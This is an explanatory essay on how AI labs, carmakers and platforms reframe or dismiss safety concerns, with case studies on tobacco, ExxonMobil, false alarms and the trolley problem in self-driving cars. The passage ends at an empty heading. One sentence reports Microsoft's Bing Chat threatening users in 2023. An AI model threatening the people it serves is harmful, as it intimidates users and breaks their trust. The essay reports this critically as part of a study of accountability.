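# How AI developers publicly dismiss or reframe safety and ethics concerns, and what effect this has

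## What does it mean for a company to reframe a safety or ethics question?

Companies that build risky technology regularly face questions about who could get hurt and who would be to blame. Their representatives often reframe these questions by answering a related one instead. This happens in many industries, and three have drawn particular attention in debates about AI: self-driving cars, social media platforms, and frontier AI labs, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose models. The substituted question is sometimes the better one to ask, but the switch can also leave a real danger undiscussed.

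Suppose a reporter at a press event for a self-driving car asks whom the car should hit if it cannot avoid everyone, and an engineer replies that the car will simply brake. The question is a version of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which every available action harms someone. The reply gives some real information, since the car does brake when it detects an obstacle, and a slower crash is nearly always milder. But the reporter asked about cases in which braking is not enough. Braking in a straight line then still amounts to a choice to hit whoever is in the car's lane and spare whoever is standing beside it. The engineer has not said who made that choice, why they made it, or who is responsible for the result. Real carmakers have given much the same reply, and how good it is depends partly on how often such cases arise.

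### Frames, reframing and dismissal

Communication researchers would describe the reporter and the engineer as using different frames. Entman's *Framing* (1993) defines framing as picking out parts of a situation and making them more noticeable or memorable, to steer the audience towards a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it morally and what to do about it. Entman's example was the Cold War frame in American news. Journalists picked out civil wars abroad as the problem, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned their atheistic aggression and recommended American support for the other side.

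The same four parts fit the press event. For the reporter, the problem is how a machine distributes unavoidable harm, the cause is a decision somebody programmed, the moral issue is whether that decision was fair, and the remedy might be a public rule. For the engineer, the problem is stopping distance, the remedy is better sensors and brakes, and there is no moral issue. Entman held that what a frame omits may matter as much as what it includes, because people rarely supply the missing interpretation themselves.

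Entman illustrated the effect of framing with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the description mentioned lives saved, 72 percent preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When it mentioned deaths, only 22 percent chose the same certain option, now worded as 400 people dying. Entman warned, however, that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone, and that people with firm prior views may resist it. He also noted that communicators sometimes frame things unconsciously, so a reframed answer is not in itself a sign of bad faith.

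Reframing means answering a question about a risk by substituting a different question, standard or responsible party. A dismissal is a public statement that a risk is unrealistic, negligible or not worth attention. The two often occur together, as when a speaker dismisses one danger and recommends attention to another. *DeflectBench* (2026), a test of how readily language models produce fallacious arguments, defines deflection as responding to a claim without engaging its substance. Neither reframing nor dismissal is quite the same as deflection, since a company can, for example, reframe a question and still engage its substance.

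Flat denial seems to be uncommon, at least in what reaches the news. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, used language models to sort the responses reported in news articles about AI incidents, drawing on 9,705 entries from three public repositories. Their category for denial and avoidance covers organisations that publicly reject responsibility, deny the harm, refuse to act, or stay silent about a harm they know of. Of roughly 24,000 labels, 288 fell in this category, a little over 1 percent. That figure doesn't measure how often companies reframe a concern. The researchers read only one article per incident, and they did not count it as denial when a company disputed technical claims but still fixed the fault. They also drew on a theory of crisis communication that separates denying a crisis from diminishing it with excuses and justifications,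 and much of what follows belongs to the second group.

### Six common moves

Six kinds of reply recur in all three industries. The sample replies here are invented, and each could be an honest answer in the right circumstances.

The most familiar way to reframe a safety question is to call the scenario unrealistic. A self-driving car company might say, "That situation will practically never come up on a real road." Engineers call such a situation an edge case, a rare event that a system was not mainly designed for. They have good reason to give rare events lower priority, because testing time is limited, and a team that spent a year on a freak accident while neglecting ordinary left turns would hurt more people. Some public fears are also mistaken. But "rare" is only informative if we know how often the event happens and how much the system will be used. An event that happens once in 100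 million miles will happen about ten times in a billion miles. A clean record can also mislead. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, recall that nine successful launches preceded the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and that this record was one reason engineers neglected the safety warnings.

Suppose instead that a parent asks whether an app steered her daughter towards videos about starving herself, and the company replies, "Most teenagers tell us the app makes them feel less alone." The company has responded to a question about a specific harm by citing an average benefit. Averages are useful for some decisions, such as whether a product should be on the market at all. Seat belts, for example, are justified by their overall benefit even though they occasionally injure someone. But if 95 users in 100 gain a little and five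 suffer serious harm, a survey of typical users will find them content and miss the kind of harm the parent asked about.

A third reply places responsibility on the user: "The manual tells drivers to keep their hands on the wheel." Drivers do ignore manuals, and people do use chatbots for things no developer intended. Harcourt (2026), a philosopher at Oxford, goes further in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, arguing that blaming AI can be a way of flattering ourselves. Harcourt calls this "us-washing", because blaming AI spares consumers from admitting that they want the products they complain about. This is a fair point about shared responsibility, but it does not show how much belongs to users and how much to the company. The company picks the product's name, default settings and warnings, and can often predict how people will misuse it. For this reason, theorists of crisis communication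 count scapegoating as a strategy of denial.

Asking for more proof is harder to assess because it sounds sensible and often is. A company might say, for example, that there is no evidence its model has ever helped anyone build a weapon. Casper and colleagues call evidence indispensable, and not everyone who asks for more of it works in industry. Governor Gavin Newsom of California did so when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI, and so have several academics who study the subject. But the company may be the one holding the evidence. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in February 2023, the company fixed the problems without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. If lawmakers then postpone disclosure rules because there is too little evidence, they prolong the shortage. Casper and colleagues conclude that the first aim of regulation should be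 to make risks easier to study.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), an analysis of public comments on US federal AI policy, found that businesses did not cite formal literature at higher rates than other commenters. Universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal citations.

Companies can also reframe a question by changing the vocabulary. Asked whether it is right to train a model on illustrators' work without paying them, a lab might answer, "Safety is our top priority, and this model passed every safety test." The narrower word is useful for testing, because a team can check whether a model gives out instructions for making a poison but would struggle to check whether it is "ethical". However, matters like pay, fairness and consent have no obvious place under "safety". Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, counted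 687 mentions of "safe" and "safety" in OpenAI's web articles for 2024, against seven of "ethics" and related words. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, examine how companies use the word to establish their own authority. Entman observed that once a term has caught on, anyone who insists on a different one risks sounding uninformed. "Safe" is also ambiguous, since it can describe a polite chatbot or a technology that will not kill anyone. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) argues that AI developers and promoters benefit from such double meanings, which among other things diffuse responsibility when harm occurs.

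Finally, a speaker can draw attention to another risk, for example by saying "If we slow down, China gets there first." Industry witnesses often invoked rivalry between countries at the US Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, according to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), and several senators took up the theme. Reducing one risk can increase another. Delaying a car that crashes less than human drivers, for instance, would lead to more deaths. But the second risk is relevant only if reducing the first would increase it. A speaker who claims this needs to support it, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes it in the case of the AI race. The article examines how long AI advantages last and whether regulation impedes innovation, and concludes that giving up oversight for speed fails even on national security grounds.

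### Ethics washing and safety-washing

Critics who see these moves repeated often come to regard them as public relations. They usually call them ethics washing, by analogy with greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates its care for the environment. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) describes ethics washing as adopting the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulation that would demand real concessions. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, reviewed existing definitions and found that they commonly describe an organisation that signals a commitment to ethics but whose intentions or behaviour don't match it.

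Their main example is the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which Google announced in March 2019 to advise it on its hardest ethical questions. The members were unpaid volunteers who were to meet four times a year, and Google's research teams were free to ignore their recommendations. Google dissolved the council after nine days, following criticism of its membership. The members may well have been sincere, but the council could not have changed much even if it had survived, because it had no power over anyone who built the products.

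Safety-washing is the same charge about safety, and people use the word in at least two ways. The essay *Beware safety-washing* uses it to mean misleading people into thinking that a product is safe or that safety is a high priority for a company. *Safetywashing* (2024) uses it more narrowly, for research that presents a general improvement in a model's abilities as progress on safety. Critics with different concerns make the charge. The concern in the first essay is very powerful future systems, whereas AlgoSoc's *'Safety Washing' at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) sided with safety engineers who were dismayed that the British government had given Elon Musk a platform at its summit despite his companies' safety record.

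In July 2026, the Axios article *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* covered a report by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The institute found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments, and its highest grade was a C+, for Anthropic. Weakening a commitment is not necessarily washing as Biddle and colleagues define it, because a company that openly lowers its standards may be acting badly but is no longer signalling one thing and doing another.

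A claim can be true even if the speaker benefits when people believe it. Biopolitical Philosophy's *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026) comes close to inferring falsehood from motive when it describes professional philosophy as largely a history of "sell-outs" who defend the rich and powerful. Even if that were right about every philosopher on a company's payroll, their arguments could still be sound. A carmaker profits when people believe that its cars brake well, and they may in fact brake well. Motive is a reason to ask for independent checks and to look for what a speaker left out. This applies to critics as well, since campaign groups need alarming findings and academics need publications.

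In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, the legal scholar Bietti (2020) identified a related mistake among critics. Bietti accepted that ethics washing was increasing but argued that the backlash had produced "ethics bashing", in which people dismiss moral philosophy itself as a cover for corporate interests. Critics who do this lose the moral reasoning they would need to say what is wrong with a company's conduct. Biddle and colleagues avoid the problem of motive by judging organisations on their behaviour, which outsiders can sometimes observe.

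### Trust and trustworthiness

A company engaged in ethics or safety washing hopes to gain trust it has not earned. Philosophers distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the person or organisation being relied on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives competence and willingness to do the thing one is trusted to do as two clear conditions for being trustworthy. A company can meet one condition without the other. A carmaker may sincerely want to protect pedestrians but lack the sensors to do it, and a platform may have excellent engineers but never assign them to the problem.

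The entry also distinguishes trust based on good evidence from trust in someone who is trustworthy. A person who has seen only favourable test results may reasonably trust a company and still be wrong. Surveys of public confidence therefore measure what the public believes, and a rise in confidence is good only if the company deserves it. For this reason, the philosopher Onora O'Neill rejects more trust as a goal in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*. She wants more trust in the trustworthy and none in the untrustworthy, and mentions the savers who gave their money to the fraudster Bernard Madoff as people who trusted too much.

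### Comparing three industries

People who question self-driving car companies, social media platforms and frontier AI labs are in a similar position, because the technology changes quickly and the company knows much more about it than any regulator. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists these two conditions, along with concentrated resources, as helping an industry to dominate the bodies meant to oversee it, and names digital platforms and AI tools as prime examples. In all three cases, software also makes or shapes the decision that hurts someone. This is why the AI Incident Database, one of the repositories that Popchanovska and colleagues used, records failures of autonomous cars, recommender systems and language models together.

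How well outsiders can check a company's claims differs by industry. A car crash injures passengers, or pedestrians who never agreed to take part, within seconds. The company holds the sensor logs, but police and hospitals keep their own records. Harm from a social media feed falls mainly on users, many of them minors, although effects on an election would reach everybody. This harm can build up over months, and only the platform has a full record of who saw what. Possible harms from AI range from bad advice given to one person to existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. AI labs keep the conversation logs, and nobody outside can examine their models. Enough miles on the road will eventually confirm or refute a carmaker's claim that some type of crash almost never happens, but nobody can test a claim about extinction by waiting to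 see.

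## How can one tell whether a dismissal was right?

To check a dismissal against later events, one first has to work out what the speaker claimed. Suppose an engineer says that the forced-choice crash, in which a car cannot avoid hitting somebody and can only affect whom it hits, is not a real problem. The engineer might mean that such crashes almost never happen, that they do little harm, that the company can prevent them, or that worrying about them takes attention away from worse dangers. Evidence for one of these claims may be irrelevant to the others. Crash counts show how often the event occurs, injury records show how bad it is, and engineering tests show whether the company can prevent it. Testing the claim about attention means comparing the problem with whatever people would otherwise work on, and the answer may differ between a company's test team and a legislature.

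A rare event can still deserve attention. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people has the same expected toll, ten deaths, as an accident certain to kill ten.

In the American dispute over nitrites in the 1970s, opponents of a ban were right that it would be a mistake, but some writers were wrong to go on to call the whole affair an unfounded scare. Meat producers add nitrites to bacon and ham to prevent botulism, a rare but often fatal form of food poisoning. Regulators considered a ban because scientists had found that nitrites can react in the body to form nitrosamines, which cause cancer. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* recounts the opponents' argument that nobody had found a single substitute that did everything nitrites do, so a ban could have brought botulism back. The attention to nitrites was still useful. The US Department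 of Agriculture kept them legal, but lowered the permitted level and required a second additive that blocks nitrosamines. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon was free of measurable nitrosamines.

Judging a dismissal also requires asking what the company knew when it spoke. A company can sincerely believe a reassurance that turns out to be false, or give a true one without any grounds for it. A carmaker that vouches for brakes it has never tested may be right by luck, but its customers have little reason to trust its next statement.

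### How much does a clean record prove?

Companies often support a claim that an event is rare by pointing out that it has never happened to them. How much this proves depends on how many chances the event has had to happen. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in *n* trials, one can be 95 percent confident that its rate is below 3/*n*. For example, if driverless cars had covered 200 million miles (an illustrative figure) without a forced-choice crash, one could be 95 percent confident that the rate of such crashes is below about one per 67 million miles.

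The rule gives the highest true rate at which a clean record would not be surprisingly lucky. If the chance of the event on any one mile is *p*, the chance of driving *n* miles without it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is almost exactly e<sup>−*np*</sup> for small *p*. Statisticians usually count a clean record as surprising if its chance is below 5 percent. Setting e<sup>−*np*</sup> equal to 0.05 gives *np* = ln 20, or about 3, so the highest rate compatible with the record is about 3/*n*.

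After 200 million miles without a forced-choice crash, that upper limit is 3 in 200 million, or one crash every 67 million miles. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year. If driverless cars drove all of them, a crash rate at the upper limit would produce about 50,000 forced-choice crashes a year.

This figure is an upper limit. The true number could be far lower or even zero, and the clean record gives little indication of how much lower. If the true number were 10,000 a year nationwide, a fleet would have a 55 percent chance of covering 200 million miles without one. At 1,000 a year, the chance would be 94 percent. Lowering the limit to 1,000 a year would take about 10 billion clean miles, fifty times as many.

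The calculation also assumes that future miles will resemble those already driven, and that someone would have noticed a forced choice if one had occurred. Miles driven mainly in sunny cities provide little evidence about icy country roads. The company might also log a forced choice as an ordinary collision, in which case its records would show none only because nobody had checked for them. Other evidence, such as reconstructions of crashes between human drivers, can narrow the range.

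The number of machines in use matters in other industries too. Hansen and Tickner cite the Rasmussen report of 1975, which put the chance of a nuclear accident like the later one at Three Mile Island at between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 per reactor per year. A country with 100 reactors would then have an accident every two and a half years on average at the higher probability, and every 250 years at the lower. The estimates also left out human error.

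### Tobacco

The best-known failed dismissal, by the tobacco industry, began with bad publicity. In December 1952 *Reader's Digest* summarised the research linking smoking to lung cancer, and a year later *Time* reported that mice painted with tobacco tar had developed tumours. On 14 December 1953 the heads of the six largest cigarette makers met secretly at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a response, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Philip Morris uses chemical industry consultants to perpetuate light cigarette myth*.

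The following month, cigarette companies ran an advertisement in 448 newspapers. Its opening, preserved in PBS Frontline's *A Frank Statement*, is milder than its reputation. The companies conceded that doctors of professional standing had carried out the mouse experiments, said only that cancer researchers did not regard the results as conclusive, and wrote that nobody should lightly dismiss serious medical research. They also promised to pay for more research, and in 1954 they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee with John W. Hill, the head of a public relations firm. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (2024) recounts that Hill had persuaded the executives that funding science would serve them better than shunning it, because research could be used to sow doubt. Brandt (2012) writes in *Inventing conflicts of interest* that the industry created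 a scientific controversy by giving academics a financial stake in it, and that several other industries have since copied the approach.

How dishonest the companies' public doubts were depends on the date. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at the cigarette maker R. J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 scientific papers and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. He also called the animal tests inconclusive, much as the advertisement did. A lawyer for the industry later recalled that many officials had expected the charges to prove false. So the doubts the companies expressed in January 1954 were one-sided, but some executives may have believed them. By 1962 another Reynolds chemist, Alan Rodgman, described the evidence against cigarettes as overwhelming and noted that the company had left much of its own data unpublished, partly because the data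 concerned substances that cause or promote cancer. Yet in 1994 tobacco executives still told Congress that nobody had proved that smoking causes cancer.

The call for more research looks just as bad in hindsight. In a 1989 survey of scientists funded by the committee's successor, only one in six said their project had anything to do with understanding how smoking affects health. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had conspired to deceive the public. An appeals court upheld part of the decision and vacated part in 2009, according to the U.S. Surgeon General's history of tobacco litigation. Critics of the AI industry often compare it to the tobacco industry, although some argue that AI firms instead advertise the dangers of their product.

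### ExxonMobil

Researchers could compare tobacco companies' public and private statements because lawsuits had forced the companies to hand over their files. Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, made a similar but more systematic comparison for ExxonMobil. They coded 187 documents: 32 internal papers, 72 peer-reviewed publications, 47 other publications and 36 *New York Times* "advertorials", which are paid advertisements written like opinion pieces. They recorded separately whether the writers accepted that climate change was real and caused by humans, that it was serious, and that it could be solved.

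Among documents that took a position on whether humans were warming the planet, 83 percent of the peer-reviewed papers and 80 percent of the internal documents acknowledged that they were. Only 12 percent of the advertorials did, and 81 percent expressed doubt. The samples were small, with 20 internal documents and 26 advertorials, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. Supran and Oreskes also found that 64 percent of all the advertorials suggested the problem might be too hard or too costly to fix, compared with 3 percent of the peer-reviewed papers.

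The researchers allowed for what people could have known at the time. They treated doubt that the planet was warming as reasonable until 1990, and doubt that humans were responsible as reasonable until 1995, the years in which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' scientific body on climate change, first reached each conclusion. This allowance greatly changes how the internal documents are classified. Without it, only 17 percent of them count as plain acknowledgement and 61 percent as a mixture of acknowledgement and doubt.

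That mixture was honest science for its time. A 1982 Exxon briefing said there was no unambiguous evidence yet that the earth was warming, but estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm it by 1.3 to 3.1°C. The advertorials presented the uncertainty to the public but left out the estimate. They also came late, with nine expressing doubt in 1997 alone, two years after the IPCC had identified a human influence on the climate.

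ExxonMobil disputed the study. Vijay Swarup, a vice president, objected that the researchers had read less than 3 percent of the available advertorials and had blurred the line between Exxon and Mobil, which were separate companies until 1999. The second objection is serious, because what Exxon's scientists knew does not show what Mobil's advertisers knew. *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (Supran and Oreskes, 2020) answers it with a Mobil report from 1983. Its writers stressed the scientific uncertainty but discussed warming of 3 to 6°F and the possibility that governments would restrict fossil fuels. Supran and Oreskes defended their sample by replying that most of the advertorials had nothing to do with climate, and that an enlarged analysis of 1,448 advertisements had strengthened their conclusion. They also complained that Swarup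 relied on a critical review ExxonMobil had paid for, but the new documents answer his objections better than that complaint does.

### How often are warnings false alarms?

The tobacco and oil cases are famous because the companies were wrong, so they cannot show how often companies are wrong. Estimating that would also require cases in which the warnings came to nothing. When the European Environment Agency was preparing the first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001, the editors invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution, but no suitable ones emerged.

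Hansen and Tickner searched more thoroughly for the second volume, in 2013. They collected 88 cases that somebody had described as regulatory false alarms and checked each against scientific reviews. A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later science gave at least "high confidence", which Hansen and Tickner set at 67 percent or more, that the risk did not exist. Only four of the 88 cases met both conditions.

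| How Hansen and Tickner classed the case | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

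The other three false alarms concerned saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. Saccharin causes bladder cancer in rats, and the United States required a warning label from 1977, but scientists now generally agree that it does not do so in people.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Responding to an earlier publication of the same analysis, Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that they had labelled highly uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. Cox argued that they had, for example, treated ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes, and assumptions about how much contaminated soil children swallow as evidence that the danger from dioxin was real. Such criteria would hide false alarms even if there were many. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but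 remain confident that genuine false alarms are few.

The selection of cases is a bigger problem. Most of the 88 cases came from a handful of works, several by authors who wanted to show that regulators overreact. Some were poor choices, such as the destruction of the ozone layer and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer, both of which Hansen and Tickner classed as real risks. These choices can discredit the people who made them, but they don't show how common real false alarms are. Hansen and Tickner also didn't draw a comparable sample of ignored warnings, so their finding that false alarms are much rarer than missed dangers has no proper basis for comparison.

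The share of false alarms also depends heavily on the undecided cases. Four of the 88 cases were false alarms, which is under 5 percent. The share rises to 12.5 percent among the 32 cases that Hansen and Tickner classed as either a real risk or a false alarm. It would be 41 percent if all the undecided risks proved harmless.

The definition also leaves out public fears that regulators never acted on, though a company can be right to dismiss those too. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a connection between the measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism. Large studies found none. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, so Hansen and Tickner did not count the case as a regulatory false alarm. But vaccination rates in Britain fell, and anyone who had dismissed the supposed link was right.

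### Hindsight and missing cases

The swine flu episode shows why a false alarm is not always a bad decision. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the pandemic of 1918–19, which killed 40 to 50 million people, and no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, but the epidemic never came. Officials suspended the programme after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, because of a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. They had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths.

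People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Hansen and Tickner argue that, given the science of the time and the number of lives at stake, it is not obvious even now that President Ford was wrong to launch mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976. There were reasons for doubt, however. British researchers had given the virus to six volunteers, and only four developed symptoms, all minor. One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. A fair judgement of Ford's decision, or of a company's dismissal of a concern, has to rest on information that people had or could have obtained at the time. If a company puts the chance of an accident at one in a hundred and the accident happens, the estimate may still have been sound, but if the company makes many such estimates and a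 third of the accidents happen, it was overconfident.

A warning can also prevent the harm that would have proved it right. If bacon producers change their recipe and nobody then gets cancer from bacon, that does not show that the original concern was foolish. Prevention does not explain why swine flu failed to return, because the virus stayed away everywhere in the world, including countries that had no part in the American programme. Usually there is no such comparison, and a company that quietly fixes a fault after public criticism may later cite the absence of accidents as proof that the critics exaggerated.

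Wrong dismissals are better remembered and documented than correct ones. When a product injures people, they sue, courts order the company to produce its documents, and historians then write about those documents. When a company correctly tells a worried customer that its product is harmless, there is nothing for anyone to investigate. Studies built on court records therefore contain far more wrong dismissals than correct ones, and no one knows the true proportion. Collections of needless scares have the opposite bias because they select cases in which the dismissal was right.

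Anyone checking the statements of a carmaker, a social media platform or an AI lab can reduce these errors by asking the same questions each time:

- Which of the four claims did the company make, in what words and on what date? A company that called an event rare did not thereby promise that it would be harmless.
- What did its own staff know at that point, and what could an outsider have found out?
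- If the company says that something has never happened, how many miles, users or conversations is that based on, and who would have noticed?
- Did the company or a regulator act on the warning in a way that could explain why the harm did not occur?
- Does the later evidence support the claim, contradict it or leave it open? A case in the last group counts neither for the company nor for its critics.

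## Were car makers right to call the trolley problem unrealistic?

The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967. In the best-known version, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a switch to send it down another track, where it will kill one. Philosophers use cases like this to study why people accept some ways of causing a death and reject others. The problem became relevant to carmakers because programmers may decide how a self-driving car will respond to an emergency years before it happens, whereas a human driver acts on instinct.

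*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys in which nearly 2,000 Americans considered versions of the trolley problem. In the first, 76 percent of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval of the sacrifice depended on how many pedestrians would be saved, and averaged 23 percent when it was only one.

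The participants were less keen to own such a car. On a scale up to 100, their median likelihood of buying was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them and a family member to save more pedestrians, and 50 for a car that would protect its passengers at all costs. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because people agree that everyone would be better off if all cars minimised deaths, yet each buyer has a reason to choose a car that puts its own passengers first. Participants also disliked the idea of a law requiring all cars to minimise deaths. Their median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. The researchers warned that the law could cause more deaths than it prevented if it delayed a technology that prevents ordinary crashes. These answers came from people paid 25 cents to imagine an unfamiliar product, and the researchers noted that opinion might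 change.

Bonnefon and colleagues conceded that such crashes "appear unlikely", but argued that some will happen once millions of driverless cars are on the road, and that programmers need a rule for them either way.

The Moral Machine, published in 2018, took the question to a much larger audience. Visitors to a website judged thirteen dilemmas in which a driverless car could stay on course or swerve, and the site collected millions of decisions from around the world. The researchers varied the potential victims' age, sex, fitness and social status, and made some of them animals. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* (Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues, 2023) points out that the experiment's designers called two of its assumptions "technologically unrealistic". They had assumed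 that the car recognised every person with complete certainty and that it knew for sure who would live or die.

### What the companies said

Google's engineers gave the industry's best-known reply. Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem'* (2016) quoted Andrew Chatham, an engineer at X, the research division of Google's parent company. Chatham said the cars had never had to pick "between the baby stroller or the grandmother". He argued that such a situation would usually mean the car had made a mistake a couple of seconds earlier, so an engineer who wanted to save lives should work on preventing the situation. If it did arise, he said, the answer was almost always to "slam on the brakes".

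Chatham had good reasons for preferring the brakes. The car's sensors are most reliable for whatever is directly ahead, and software can control a car more precisely when braking than when swerving. Chatham also allowed for exceptions by saying "almost always". According to Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?*, the robotics entrepreneur Rodney Brooks went further, saying that these questions never come up for human drivers and won't for self-driving cars either.

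Yet Google had already partly answered the question of whom to protect. In March 2016 Chris Urmson, then head of its self-driving car project, told the *Los Angeles Times* that the cars would try hardest to avoid hitting "unprotected road users", such as cyclists (quoted in Ethics Alarms, 2017). Urmson's rule is compatible with Chatham's advice to brake, but it also sets a moral priority that the public could discuss.

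Mercedes-Benz gave a blunter answer in October 2016 and withdrew it about a week later. Christoph von Hugo, the company's manager of driver assistance and safety systems, told *Car and Driver* that if a car could be sure of saving only one person, it should "save the one in the car". *Mercedes-Benz’s Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders* (Morris, 2016) reported the reasoning that crashes are chaotic, so a car that sacrificed its passenger to spare bystanders could not know what would happen to the bystanders next. Von Hugo also told the magazine that the question would matter less than people believed, because 99 percent of the company's engineering work went into preventing such situations.

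Daimler, which owned Mercedes-Benz, responded that *Car and Driver* had misquoted von Hugo. In a statement printed in Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians*, the company denied that a programmer or a machine has any right to judge whose life is worth more. It added that German law does not permit a decision in favour of one person and against another. When Jalopnik contacted *Car and Driver*, the magazine had not yet heard from Mercedes about any mistake.

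Daimler's statement did not explain what its cars would do in an unavoidable crash, because refusing to weigh lives does not determine whether a car should brake or swerve. Daimler did call for a broad international debate on the legal and ethical issues, which was a more serious response than predicting that the question would become irrelevant.

The results of Bonnefon and colleagues suggest why a carmaker would rather not say whom its cars would protect. If it promises to sacrifice passengers when this saves more lives, it may lose customers, and if it promises to protect passengers first, it will anger other road users. Freewheeling quotes the psychologist Joshua Greene, who argues that any principle a manufacturer adopts will be open to compelling criticism, so companies have little incentive to publicise one.

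### What the companies wrote in their official reports

Remarks to journalists may not represent a whole industry. In *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry*, Martinho, Herber and colleagues (2021) examined what companies put in writing. They found 86 usable business and technical reports from 29 of the 66 companies that held a permit to test self-driving cars in California in June 2020. The 29 included Waymo, Tesla, Apple, Toyota and General Motors. For comparison, they reviewed 238 academic papers on the ethics of self-driving cars, 195 theoretical and 43 empirical.

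They looked for 21 ethical issues in the company reports, adapted from a list another researcher had compiled from published AI ethics guidelines. They then checked their reading with a program that searched for keywords linked to each issue.

More than half of the academic papers mentioned the trolley problem. Martinho and colleagues found no discussion in the company reports of a car having to make a difficult moral choice between victims. More companies addressed safety and cybersecurity than any other issue, followed by the common good and sustainability, human oversight, and the link between science and policy. Fewer companies wrote about accountability, though some did so at length. None addressed fairness, non-discrimination and justice, or the hidden costs of the technology.

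The companies did write about rare and dangerous situations, but treated them as testing problems. General Motors said it tested its vehicles on everything from daily driving to "rare edge cases". AutoX, a developer of self-driving technology, wrote of "infinite edge cases that may be difficult or dangerous to reproduce in reality". The chipmaker Nvidia mentioned scenarios too dangerous to test on real roads. In these passages, an edge case is something the car has to handle correctly, which implies there is a correct way to handle it. The trolley problem is about cases where people disagree about what the correct way is.

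Nuro, which makes small delivery vehicles that carry no people, came closest to discussing a dilemma. It wrote that if a collision was unavoidable, its vehicle could put the safety of humans and occupied vehicles ahead of its own contents. Few people would object to sacrificing groceries to save a pedestrian, so Nuro could state its priorities with little risk of criticism. A company that carries passengers has a harder choice to explain, between the safety of people inside the vehicle and those outside it.

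Several companies wrote about fault instead. Intel described a system that would always brake in time for a pedestrian unless the pedestrian was running "super-humanly fast". Its subsidiary Mobileye said that a car following its safety model would "never initiate a dangerous situation" and so would never cause an accident. Toyota's goal was a vehicle "never responsible for a crash". A car that achieved these aims would prevent many deaths, but the aims shift the question from who gets hurt to who is to blame. Suppose a bus swerves into the path of a driverless car on a bridge, and the car can either brake and hit the bus or steer into the side of the bridge. The bus driver is at fault, but the choice still affects the danger to the car's passenger and the people on the bus.

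Liability law may encourage companies to think this way. Martinho and colleagues recount an argument that a manufacturer could face punitive damages if it programmed a car to swerve towards a smaller group of people, because a court might find that it had targeted them intentionally. If the car stayed on course and killed more people, the manufacturer might owe only ordinary compensation. Martinho and colleagues consider this argument legally simplistic, but they accept that it shows a tension between what is ethical and what is easiest to defend in court.

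The study shows that companies kept moral dilemmas out of their formal publications, but not that they ignored the dilemmas. Companies write such reports to impress investors, customers and regulators. The researchers left out blog posts and other web pages that might later disappear, and they could not observe what engineers discussed among themselves.

### Criticism of the dilemma from outside the industry

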